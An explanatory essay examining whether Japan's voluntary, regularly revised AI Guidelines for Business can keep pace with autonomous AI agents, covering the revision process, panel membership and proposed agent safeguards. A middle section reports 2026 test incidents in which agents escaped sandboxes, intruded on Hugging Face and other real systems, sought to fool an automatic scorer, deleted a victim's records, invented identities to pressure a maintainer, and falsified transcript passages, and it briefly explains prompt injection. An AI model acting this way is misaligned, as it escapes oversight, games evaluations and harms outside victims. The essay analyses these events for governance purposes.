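# Can Japan's voluntary, regularly revised AI rules keep pace with autonomous AI agents?

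## What agile governance is, and what keeping pace would mean

Agile governance is the Japanese government's approach to regulating AI and other technologies that change quickly. Officials set broad goals, let the companies that build and use the technology decide how to meet them, and revise the rules repeatedly as they learn from experience. For AI, most of those rules are voluntary guidelines. Ignoring them carries no fine, but a company can still face penalties if its use of AI breaks older laws, such as those on personal data or copyright.

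The approach is a response to slow legislation. Parliaments can take years to write a statute and bring it into force, and AI can change a great deal in that time. In *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), Japan's communications ministry (MIC) and economy ministry (METI) gave this lag as one reason for choosing guidelines over legal duties.

But the two ministries revise their guidelines about once a year, while AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, gain new abilities within months. It is unclear whether voluntary rules revised yearly can keep up. The government seems to have doubts. On 27 November 2026, its AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

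### Soft law, binding law and AI agents

Soft law is guidance that carries no legal penalty. Train companies in Japan, for example, ask passengers to switch their phones to silent, and most people do, though they wouldn't be fined if they didn't. In August 2026, the government similarly urged AI companies, including foreign ones that offer services in Japan, to disclose the data their systems learn from (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026).

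Binding law consists of statutes and regulations that impose duties, such as keeping to a speed limit. Officials and courts enforce these duties with orders, fines or judgments.

The two differ in what happens to someone who refuses to comply, which a document's title may not show. Japan has had an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, since 2025. But it gives companies only "duties to endeavor", with no penalty for falling short, as the legal scholar Hiroki Habuka explains in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS. In practice, the Act works much like a guideline for companies.

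MIC and METI define an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", and add that a modest degree of autonomy is enough. An ordinary chatbot asked about flights to Osaka produces a list. An agent given the same request might compare the fares, buy a seat and email the itinerary to a colleague. A person has a chance to catch the chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but the agent may have spent the money before anyone notices an error.

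### From principles to a method

In March 2019, before it had settled on a method for governing AI, the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The principles have three aims: respect for human dignity, room for people of diverse backgrounds to pursue their own well-being, and sustainability. Hardly anyone would object to aims this general, but their generality also makes them weak as rules. An engineer cannot work out from "dignity" how to test a system or when to switch it off.

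METI set up a study group in the same year to work on the "how". Its members were mostly professors of law and economics, engineers, lawyers and company executives. The group published three reports. *Governance Innovation* (METI, 2020) argued that traditional regulation suits a society that changes slowly, where people collect the data and make the decisions, and where business stays within national borders. Digital technology undermines all of these conditions. The group therefore proposed that laws should set goals instead of prescribing conduct in detail, with non-binding guidelines to help companies reach those goals. *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (METI, 2021) named the model agile governance and set out its cycle. The last report (METI, 2022) covered how to put the cycle into practice and the incentives it would need.

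The group defines governance very broadly, to include any technical, organisational or social system that people design to keep risks "at an acceptable level" while getting the most out of innovation. Encryption, contracts, insurance policies and statutes all count. The current guidelines change this to a level acceptable "to stakeholders", but stakeholders can disagree about what is acceptable. A company that saves money with an agent and a customer whose data the agent handles may accept quite different levels of risk.

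Habuka led the first report as a METI official and was lead author of the third. He is now a research professor at Kyoto University, runs a company called Smart Governance, advises the government and consults for leading companies, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Hiroki Habuka*. Much of the case for agile governance in English comes from him, and he knows the design better than almost anyone but also has a stake in its success.

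For AI, the approach now rests on these main instruments:

- the Social Principles of 2019, which supply the values;
- the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three older sets of guidelines in April 2024 and which MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) calls a "living document";
- the AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, and the guideline that the government issued under it that December;
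- the government's own guideline for buying and using generative AI in ministries, from May 2025;
- evaluation guides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), founded in February 2024;
- the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct and voluntary reporting scheme that Japan launched through the G7 group of rich democracies;
- existing laws on matters such as personal data, copyright and product safety, which do carry penalties.

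### How the cycle works

The cycle is easiest to follow with a case. Imagine a retailer that wants an AI agent to reorder stock.

The retailer first analyses conditions and risks, including what the agent can reach, who could lose money, which laws apply, and what competitors and suppliers are doing. Next it sets goals, for instance that shelves stay full and that the agent never commits more money than the business can afford. Then it designs a system to meet them. The system includes rules and people as well as software, such as the spending cap in the code, the rule about who may raise the cap, and the person who handles suppliers' complaints. The retailer then puts the system into operation, monitors it, and tells the people it affects how it works and what remedies they have. Afterwards it evaluates the results against its goals. If the agent ordered ten times too much ice cream in a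 cold week, for example, the retailer would add a check on unusual quantities and carry on.

The cycle so far is ordinary management, which business schools teach as plan-do-check-act and METI drew as an inner loop of design, operation and evaluation. Agile governance is distinctive because it adds an outer loop, in which the goals themselves are reviewed. Suppose the suppliers start using agents too, and the retailer's agent begins to bargain with them. It never exceeds its cap, so it still meets the original goal. But perhaps the agents have settled into a pattern that keeps prices high, or one supplier has found wording that always gets the retailer's agent to place an order. The retailer then has to reconsider its goals. Habuka has explained that the outer loop is needed because the inner one is not enough when the environment, risks and goals keep changing.

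Ministries are supposed to run the same cycle on their guidelines and laws. Habuka describes the AI Promotion Act as plan-do-check-act on a national scale, in which the government adopts a basic plan, carries out measures, studies cases of harm and amends its policies. Many cycles therefore run at once, at very different speeds. A company can change a spending cap in an afternoon, but a ministry has to consult its panels before it revises a guideline. The study group did not expect constitutional values to change quickly.

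The group also did not want to leave everything to companies. It used "governance of governance" to mean first deciding which matters to handle through law, which through guidelines and which to leave to the market. METI accepted that detailed regulation might be right where an accident could be extremely serious, and gave nuclear power plants as the example.

### The case for it

Advocates of agile governance argue first that companies understand their own systems, while officials mostly see them from outside. At the *Roundtable talk in NBL magazine* (2021), Habuka argued that top-down rules assume a society simple and predictable enough for the government to prescribe the right ones. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the economist who chaired the study group, added in his preface to the first report that more and more business runs on program code, and that it is unclear how well laws written in ordinary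 language can govern code.

Yanagawa also pointed out that none of this is entirely new. Bank regulators have long known less than the banks, and the international capital rules for banks are based on that premise. The example matters more than he suggested, because countries put those rules into binding law. A regulator's ignorance is a good reason to draft rules carefully, or to make companies hand over information, but it doesn't settle whether the rules should be binding.

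Rules also tend to go out of date. Scholars of technology law describe a "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than the law that governs it and the gap widens. In CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), Habuka warned that static and detailed regulation of AI could also stifle innovation. Japan offers good evidence that rules can outlast the reasons for them. Since 2021 the government has been identifying and revising "analog regulations", which require a person to do something, such as inspect a site by eye or be present in person. It found 8,162 laws, regulations and official circulars to revise, and had dealt with 7,983 of them, about 98 percent, by the end of May 2025. This shows that a determined government can rewrite its rules in bulk, although it took about four years.

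The staleness argument is also a stronger objection to detailed rules than to legally binding ones. A rule to inspect a tank by eye once a year goes out of date much more easily than a rule to keep the tank from leaking, and either could be a guideline or a statute. This is why the study group wanted the law to set goals.

Early rules may also aim at the wrong thing. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, society can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widely embedded that it is hard to change. Agile governance tries to get around the dilemma by acting early, with rules that are easy to correct. However, a technology can still be hard to reverse even if its rules are easy to revise. MIC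 and METI can publish a new version of a document whenever they like, but if thousands of companies have already rebuilt their purchasing or customer service around agents, those systems will be hard to change.

Japan also had motives other than speed. MIC and METI cited the country's shrinking workforce, a problem AI might relieve, as background to their choice. Habuka's lecture slides, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* (2024), list a severe shortage of workers, the lack of a strong reason to regulate, and a culture friendly to AI. A government with those views might prefer soft law even if it could legislate quickly.

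### What the case takes for granted

All this works only if companies follow guidance that they are free to ignore. METI had reason to be wary. Its third report looked back at Japan's Corporate Governance Code, which asks listed companies to follow each principle or explain publicly why they don't. In a survey that METI presented in 2018, half of the responding companies preferred to comply and avoid explaining as far as possible, and 28 percent admitted that they complied only formally and had not yet put some measures into practice.

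METI's study group proposed strict liability for accidents involving highly uncertain products, so a company would be liable for the damage even if nobody proved it careless. A company that disclosed what it knew, helped investigators and fixed the fault could escape prosecution for a risk nobody had foreseen. One that refused would face heavy fines and could lose its certification. Insurance and public funds would compensate victims. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from NBR, an American research institute on Asia, notes that people sometimes misread Japan's approach as "hands-off". The misreading is understandable, because the AI Promotion Act contains none of the penalties the study group proposed.

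Someone also has to notice harm before the cycle can correct it. According to Habuka, enforcement in Japan depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred, whereas EU authorities can act because a company skipped a required process. METI's cautionary example was Facebook, whose internal research had found harm to teenage users. Outsiders learned of this only when a former employee leaked the research in 2021. METI's remedies included protection for whistle-blowers and a central store of data on accidents and near misses.

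Somebody also has to be able to repair the damage. The study group wrote that societies need to "tolerate failures" and learn from them. That is sensible when a refund can settle the failure, as with an unwanted order of ice cream, but a customer file that an agent has sent to a stranger can't be recalled. By making an exception for nuclear plants, the group concedes that learning from a failure afterwards is too late when the damage is grave enough. The group leaves open which uses of AI agents, if any, should be treated the same way.

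### Four delays

"Keeping pace" can mean almost anything unless it refers to particular stretches of time. Four of them matter here.

The notice delay runs from when a risk appears to when someone able to act on it becomes aware of it. The drafting delay runs from that point to written guidance. The adoption delay is the time companies then need to put the guidance into practice in their software, contracts and staff training. The correction delay runs from an actual harm to its correction, whether by compensation, a repaired system or a changed rule.

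The delays in noticing a new risk, drafting guidance and adopting it add up to the time during which companies that wait for official guidance do nothing about the risk. Better companies will act sooner, and agile governance relies on them to do so. Voluntary rules keep pace with agents if the total delay is shorter than the time in which agents change enough to make the guidance out of date. A yearly revision cycle already takes up much of that time. If risks come to light evenly through the year, the average wait for the next edition is six months and the longest is nearly twelve, even if the ministries could draft the text in a day. The correction delay matters most when the total is long, because more then depends on putting things right afterwards.

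The same test applies to binding law. It usually takes much longer to draft, which is the strongest practical argument for Japan's approach, but the other delays may well be shorter. A duty to report incidents can reveal a risk sooner, a fixed deadline backed by fines gives companies a reason to hurry, and an authority that can order a company to stop doesn't have to persuade it first. For example, guidelines that take one year to write and three more to be put into practice take four years in total, while a statute that takes two years to write and one more to be put into practice takes three.

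## How AI agents change the risks, and how quickly

Most AI agents run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but they can also plan, use tools such as a browser or a payment system, and remember earlier work. Matsushita's overview of the problems that agents raise, *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* (2026), describes a move from AI that people use to AI that people entrust with a task. (Matsushita works at JIPDEC, a Japanese digital-economy foundation.) Each added ability brings its own risk, and some of the resulting harms are much harder to put right than others.

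### What can go wrong when AI acts

Planning lets an early mistake carry through later steps. Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a trip to Osaka on the 14th, and the agent reads the date as the 15th. It books a flight for the wrong day and a hotel for the wrong night, and moves two other meetings to make room. Each of these steps is sensible given the date the agent read, so none of them looks like an error. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 82 percent of the time, but a fifty-step task only about 36 percent. An agent that checks its own work should do better.

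When an agent can use tools, its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. The manager can cancel the hotel but can't unsend an email that gave a client the wrong date. Tools also expose the agent to text written by strangers. To plan the trip, it reads web pages, reviews and attachments, and an attacker can hide an instruction in any of them, such as to forward the manager's inbox to an outside address. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A chatbot may respond to the hidden instruction with a strange answer, but an agent may carry it out.

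The damage then depends on what the agent can reach. The usual advice is to give an agent only the access rights its task needs, a principle called least privilege. For the trip, that might be the calendar and a payment card with a low limit. But handing over the whole mailbox is quicker than working out which folders the agent needs, and the extra access causes no trouble until something goes wrong. *生成 AI および AI エージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a guide for companies by trainees at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), warns that harm tends to spread further as autonomy increases, because the system can operate tools and read data without anyone stepping in.

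Memory makes an agent more useful but harder to check. Matsushita points out that an agent may act on stored preferences its user no longer holds. The user may also have little idea how much the agent has stored.

Employers who delegate authority can't watch an employee all day, so they mostly see results. But an employee can usually explain a decision, while an AI agent may not be able to. Responsibility also spreads across companies. For example, one company builds the model, another turns it into a booking service, and a third gives the service to its staff. If the agent books the wrong flight, the fault may lie in the model, the service's settings or a manager's vague request. Each company sees only its own part, so it is hard to work out who should pay.

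Agents can also pass work to other agents. The trip agent might hand the hotel search to a second agent, which uses a third to compare prices. Matsushita notes that such a group can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input and no person follows the whole chain. A hidden instruction can also pass from one agent to the next.

Matsushita concludes that agents undermine the assumption behind much AI regulation, including the EU AI Act, that people can identify and assess risks in advance. Agents act in situations their designers never considered, and the same agent can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another. This supports Japan's preference for rules that are easy to revise, but not its reliance on correcting problems after they cause harm, at least where nobody can notice or repair the damage.

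The obvious safeguard is to make the agent wait for a person to approve an action. In January 2026, Singapore's government recommended requiring human approval at important checkpoints. But Matsushita observes that nobody has a settled method for choosing those checkpoints when an agent makes thousands of small decisions. If a person has to approve every action, the agent saves no time, and after dozens of requests that person will probably approve without reading.

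### Repairable and irreparable harm

The IPA guide lists seven kinds of harm: leaked information, actions beyond the permissions granted, tampering with systems or data, service interruptions, false or poor output, harm to third parties, and excessive charges. Some are much harder to fix than others.

Excessive charges and wrong bookings are among the easiest agent errors to correct, because customers can spot them, complain and get a refund. Such errors will probably be the most common, and agile governance suits them well because each costs little, leaves a record and gives the provider a reason to fix the fault for all its customers. But if ten thousand people use the same booking agent, one faulty update could produce ten thousand wrong bookings in an afternoon, and refunds might not arrive in time for customers to travel.

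Whether a company can undo tampering depends on its backups. Without good ones, a deleted customer file may be lost for good. A leak is harder to undo because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. The size of a harm is also a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. A leaked home address may be a minor event for a company but a lasting danger to the person who lives there.

Harm to third parties is the hardest to handle, especially when an agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems. The victim has no contract with the agent's user and no access to the agent's records, and may not know that an agent was involved. Such intrusions are presumably rare, but they can happen within hours, long before a company reviews its goals or a ministry reviews its guidelines.

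### Intrusions during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

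Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

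OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), one of the company's teams saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message exchange or realise what it meant. The notice delay was about eight weeks, counted from those first signs.

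Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started checking its own test records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day, it found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

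In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which had taken about seven months to come to light. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but it now concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In one incident, the model had deleted some of the victim's records. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release.

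The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that July. Its *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They found no harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

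All these models were doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday tasks such as booking flights. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and UK AISI could not say how likely it was outside tests. The incidents are better evidence of whether organisations notice what their agents do. OpenAI contacted the victim of its own agents to ask whether it was a victim too, which suggests that companies can miss what their agents do even though they may know their own systems better than officials do. An ordinary business that uses an agent is unlikely to search its records as thoroughly as Anthropic did, and those records may be unreliable. METR found small passages that the agents themselves had falsified in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

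Voluntary disclosure worked to some extent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI admitted its part, and Anthropic then looked for similar cases and urged other developers to do the same. But outsiders learned much of this on the companies' terms. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its own conclusions, but said that the danger of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its drafting decisions. An investigator with legal powers would not depend on such invitations.

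Agile governance also assumes that companies will follow good guidance. UK AISI publishes advice on containing agents during tests, and it had no product to sell. Yet after judging open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A retailer with less expertise could make the same mistake, even with the best intentions.

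Business users also have less information. Matsushita cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which examined 30 agent systems. For 25 of them, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests. There was no information on outside testing for 23, and only 4 had published evaluations specific to agents. Even a willing company can't judge an agent's risks well if the developer doesn't share its test results.

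The 2026 intrusions were far less serious than the nuclear accidents for which METI's study group made its exception, but the same capabilities used against a hospital or a bank could do damage that no later revision of the rules would undo. The case for duties that apply before release is therefore stronger for intrusion than for any other harm that agents can cause. A foreign developer's test could also harm a Japanese company that uses no agents itself, and guidelines for the company's own use of AI would not protect it.

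### How fast agents are improving

MIC and METI published version 1.2 of their guidelines, the first to define AI agents, on 31 March 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a week later. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to take over a small simulated company network that the institute uses to test hacking ability. The model completed the 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was weakly defended and nobody was trying to stop the attack, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

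It then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had broken through it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time. UK AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, so the public would not get the same results. Even so, the best models had gone from beating the easy network less than half the time to beating the hard one every time, in eight months and within the life of a single version of the Japanese guidelines.

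UK AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, such as 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a new trend or a single jump.

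Suppose that a model can reliably complete a one-hour task on the day the ministries publish their yearly revision. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, it will reach nearly three hours by the next revision. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach nearly six. These figures cover only hacking, and models may improve more slowly at the tasks that matter to a retailer. But long office tasks require some of the same abilities, such as keeping to a plan and working around obstacles.

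Stronger models do not necessarily behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the most worrying of its incidents as a test, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ, so the results don't show which company's models are safer, but they make it unwise to base guidance on the assumption that each new model will behave better than the last.

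Powerful abilities also spread beyond the companies that develop them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch off a copy that someone is misusing. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in UK AISI's hacking tests. UK AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If a ministry waits a year to respond to a new ability, that ability may therefore no longer be confined to a few large companies that officials could contact directly.

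Some guidance goes out of date more slowly. Giving an agent only the access it needs is good advice however capable the agent is. Advice about which tests are adequate, or which actions an agent can safely take without approval, depends much more on what current models can do, as did UK AISI's decision about internet access. Annual revision may be enough for the general principles in the Japanese guidelines, but it is too slow for practical advice on the most capable agents.

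### Agents in Japanese companies

How widely Japanese companies use agents depends partly on what counts as one. The IPA guide says agents are hard to separate from other generative AI, because products that began as chatbots can now manage a calendar or operate other software. Microsoft has added an agent mode to the AI assistant in its office programs. A company that bought the assistant to draft documents may acquire an agent through an update, without anyone considering what it should be allowed to do.

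Companies also buy agents deliberately. According to Matsushita, Japanese businesses are introducing them in customer support and internal help desks. Matsushita's example is AI Worker, which a subsidiary of the internet company CyberAgent launched in March 2025. The American software company Salesforce had more than 18,500 contracts for its agent product by October 2025. The Japanese government's basic plan for AI, from December 2025, calls for research into an "AI economy" in which agents also do business with one another.

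A help-desk agent that only answers staff questions can do little lasting damage, while one that can reset passwords could let an intruder in. What agents can access is therefore a better guide to the risk than how many companies use them. Managers may not know about all the agents in use or everything they can access, because employees also use AI tools that their company hasn't approved. The IPA guide warns that very strict internal rules can drive more employees to use such tools in secret.

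According to the guide, vague fears hold some companies back, others go ahead without understanding the risks, and those with tight budgets and few staff cannot realistically apply large official guidelines as they stand. The guide is meant to be more practical, but it leaves out restricted models such as Claude Mythos because few of its readers can use them. It expires two years after publication.

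## How the guidelines are written and revised

MIC and METI write the AI Guidelines for Business, and each ministry consults its own panel of outside members. Officials from both ministries and Japan AISI form a joint secretariat that prepares the drafts, with help from the consulting firm PwC. A senior MIC body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, then approves each new version, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026). Parliament is not involved, so the ministries could in principle revise the guidelines as often as they liked.

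### One revision from start to finish

Version 1.2 took six months. Work began on 30 September 2025 with a one-page list of possible topics, MIC's *令和7年度AI事業者ガイドライン更新検討事項（案）* (2025). AI agents were near the top of the list. Panel members sent in suggestions between 15 and 31 October, and the secretariat sorted them for a meeting of MIC's panel on 2 December. The questions for that meeting included how companies use agents, what can go wrong and what to do about it (MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点*, 2025). Both panels discussed the planned changes in February. METI's panel held its last meeting of the round on 5 March 2026, and MIC's panel and the senior conference met together on 12 March. The ministries published the new version on 31 March.

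According to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), the ministries released a draft of version 1.0 in December 2023 and took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. Their outline of version 1.2 still lists public comments among their ways of gathering opinions, along with working groups and consultation of about 100 experts. But the timetable that MIC (2025) drew up for version 1.2 had no public comment period. The ministries surveyed companies, but members of the public apparently had no formal way to give their opinions about agents before that version came out. The plan for the next version doesn't appear to include a comment period either, judging by Nihon Jiji Shimbun's news report *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026).

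### Who sits on the panel

In October 2026, MIC's panel had 32 members and was chaired by Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University. The August membership list, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026), has 15 academics and researchers, 11 company employees, two lawyers and two people from AI associations. Of the other two members, one comes from a housewives' federation that campaigns for consumers and one from a group concerned with older people and technology. Nineteen public bodies, including the privacy regulator and the defence ministry, send observers.

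The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT Data, Rakuten and SoftBank, all large technology or telecoms businesses. Nobody on the list represents small companies or local government, although the guidelines are meant for both. OpenAI and Anthropic have no seat, even though their agents were behind most of the intrusions that came to light in the summer of 2026.

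The conference that approves each version also includes company representatives, among them the president of Fujitsu and senior staff from Sony, IBM and NTT Data (MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, 2026). Fujitsu therefore helps both discuss the drafts and approve the final version.

### Has industry captured the process?

A sceptic would call this industry capture, meaning that companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. The usual reply is the general argument for agile governance, that practitioners have the knowledge. Company employees are also a minority on MIC's panel. But a company that knows how agents fail may still prefer light guidance, so its knowledge is a stronger reason to consult it than to let it help approve the text.

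Members' comments are a better test than the number of seats. METI publishes its panel's minutes without the speakers' names, so outsiders can't tell whether a request came from a company or a consumer group. But they can compare the requests in METI's *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of 10 February, with the version of the guidelines that the ministries published seven weeks later.

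Several requests match the final text. One member suggested giving agents minimal permissions and running them in an isolated environment, because they keep working without anyone involved. Version 1.2 recommends least privilege. Someone else objected to listing "wrong orders" as a risk of agents, since whether an order is wrong depends on its purpose, and preferred to describe the agent as acting against a person's intention. The published risk is behaviour that people did not intend. Another request was to make clear that the definitions could change. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), a marked-up comparison with version 1.1, shows the words "including the definitions" added to the sentence about updating the guidelines as a "living document". Together, these changes suggest that comments have an effect, though the secretariat may already have planned some of them.

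The ministries turned down other requests. One member wanted to postpone defining agents and their specific risks because the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was still working on its own definition. With yearly revisions, that would have delayed the additions until March 2027 at the earliest. The ministries were right to go ahead, given how widely companies were already using agents.

Under the guidelines' main clause on security, companies should take "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". At the meeting on 5 March, a member said this was too general and suggested mentioning specific measures such as sandboxing, which means running software in a closed-off space where it can't affect other systems (METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨*, 2026). The ministries kept the general wording.

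A member also asked that day for a basic account of how responsibility is divided between agents and people. The request presumably came too late, as publication was only 26 days away. The secretariat presented a draft covering the subject in October 2026, and companies should get the guidance in late March 2027, more than a year after the member asked for it.

In the February minutes, members asked for stronger safeguards as well as for delay, and some warned that avoiding AI can be a risk too, so the minutes don't read like a record of companies weakening a draft. But a panel that revises voluntary guidelines has little reason to discuss whether they should be voluntary, so companies that oppose binding rules don't have to argue against them there. The closest anyone came to raising that question in February was to propose a "duty to endeavor" to keep AI-driven machines such as robots under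 control.

Outsiders can check less of the current round. A new working group is reviewing how the guidelines classify AI risks, as a METI panel member had called for in February. It met three times between August and 26 October 2026, and the secretariat withheld its papers each time, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Secrecy may help members speak freely about unfinished ideas, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing which risks the group considered and dropped. This weakens the claim that the process is open to everyone with a stake in it.

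### Four versions in two years

| Version | Published | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | n/a |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | 217 |
| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | 126 |
| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | 368 |
| Next | Late March 2027 (planned) | About 360 |

The ministries are revising the guidelines less often. They published two revisions in the first year and one in the second, and plan one for the third. The longest gap so far, 368 days, covers the period when Japanese companies began buying AI agents.

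### What version 1.2 contains on agents

Version 1.1 did not define an AI agent. Its general principles, such as safety and security, applied to agents as to other AI systems, but each company had to work out for itself what those principles meant for software that could spend the company's money.

In version 1.2, MIC and METI added their definition of an agent, which requires only modest autonomy. A footnote distinguishes agents from "agentic AI", their term for systems that combine several agents. A member of METI's panel had warned that Japanese businesses call both "AI agents". The broad definition won't go out of date quickly. However, it covers both a calendar assistant and an agent that can break into computer networks, so it doesn't help a company decide which of its agents need the most care.

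The ministries also added new risks, including unintended behaviour when an agent acts on its own and more targets and methods for attackers. The measures they added include human approval steps and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. But Nihon Jiji Shimbun pointed out that the ministries presented these measures as points to bear in mind, without making clear who should carry them out. A company that bought a booking agent might not know whether it or the seller was responsible for limiting the agent's access.

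Agents are also easy to miss in the appendix, which is meant to show companies how to apply the principles. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) has a table of 21 risks, from false output to energy use, and none of its headings is specific to agents. Agents do appear among the benefits, including one that manages a company's social media, from writing posts to analysing the response.

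The security clause shows why it is hard to write guidance that lasts. The wording "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time" will still be correct in ten years, because the standard rises with the technology. But a retailer can't tell from this wording which measures to take. An instruction to run agents in a sandbox would be much more useful now, though it might need rewriting after a year or two. The ministries put some of the detail in a separate MIC guideline on technical security measures from the same month, which they cite in a footnote to the clause. This keeps the main text short and stable, but a company then has to find, read and keep up with two documents.

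The English translation also changed slightly. In version 1.1, companies were to estimate the risks of AI "beforehand", but version 1.2 omits that word. This may only be a translator's edit, but the omission suits agents, whose risks can change whenever someone connects them to a new tool.

### The draft of October 2026

At a meeting of MIC's panel on 30 October 2026, seven months after version 1.2 came out, the secretariat said that its measures for agents were only basic. It had added them to existing entries on older kinds of AI, so they were not systematically organised. This is how agile governance is supposed to work, but it also means that companies will have spent a year with guidance on agents that its own drafters considered inadequate.

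The secretariat proposed a table that sorts the measures into six groups:

- managing permissions and preventing misuse;
- controlling what agents do on their own;
- keeping the information that agents learn and remember sound;
- connecting agents to outside services and to other agents;
- ensuring safety;
- preventing people from trusting agents too much, through design and training.

Each measure has separate tasks for the developer, the provider and the business user. Two rows show how this works:

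| Measure | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the data that the model can consult | Keeps the agent's access to tools and other software to a minimum | Regularly checks that the agent has not exceeded its permissions |
| Detecting and stopping abnormal behaviour | Builds in a "circuit breaker" that halts the system | Monitors the whole service | Sets out what staff should do, including how to stop the agent |

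For the retailer whose agent reorders stock, under the row on least privilege, the developer of the underlying model would restrict the data that the model can draw on. The provider, which turns the model into an ordering service, would let the agent read stock levels and place orders but not open the payroll. The retailer would check from time to time that the agent was still using only what it needed. These checks matter because access tends to grow. Someone might give the agent access to the company's mailbox during a busy week and forget to revoke it.

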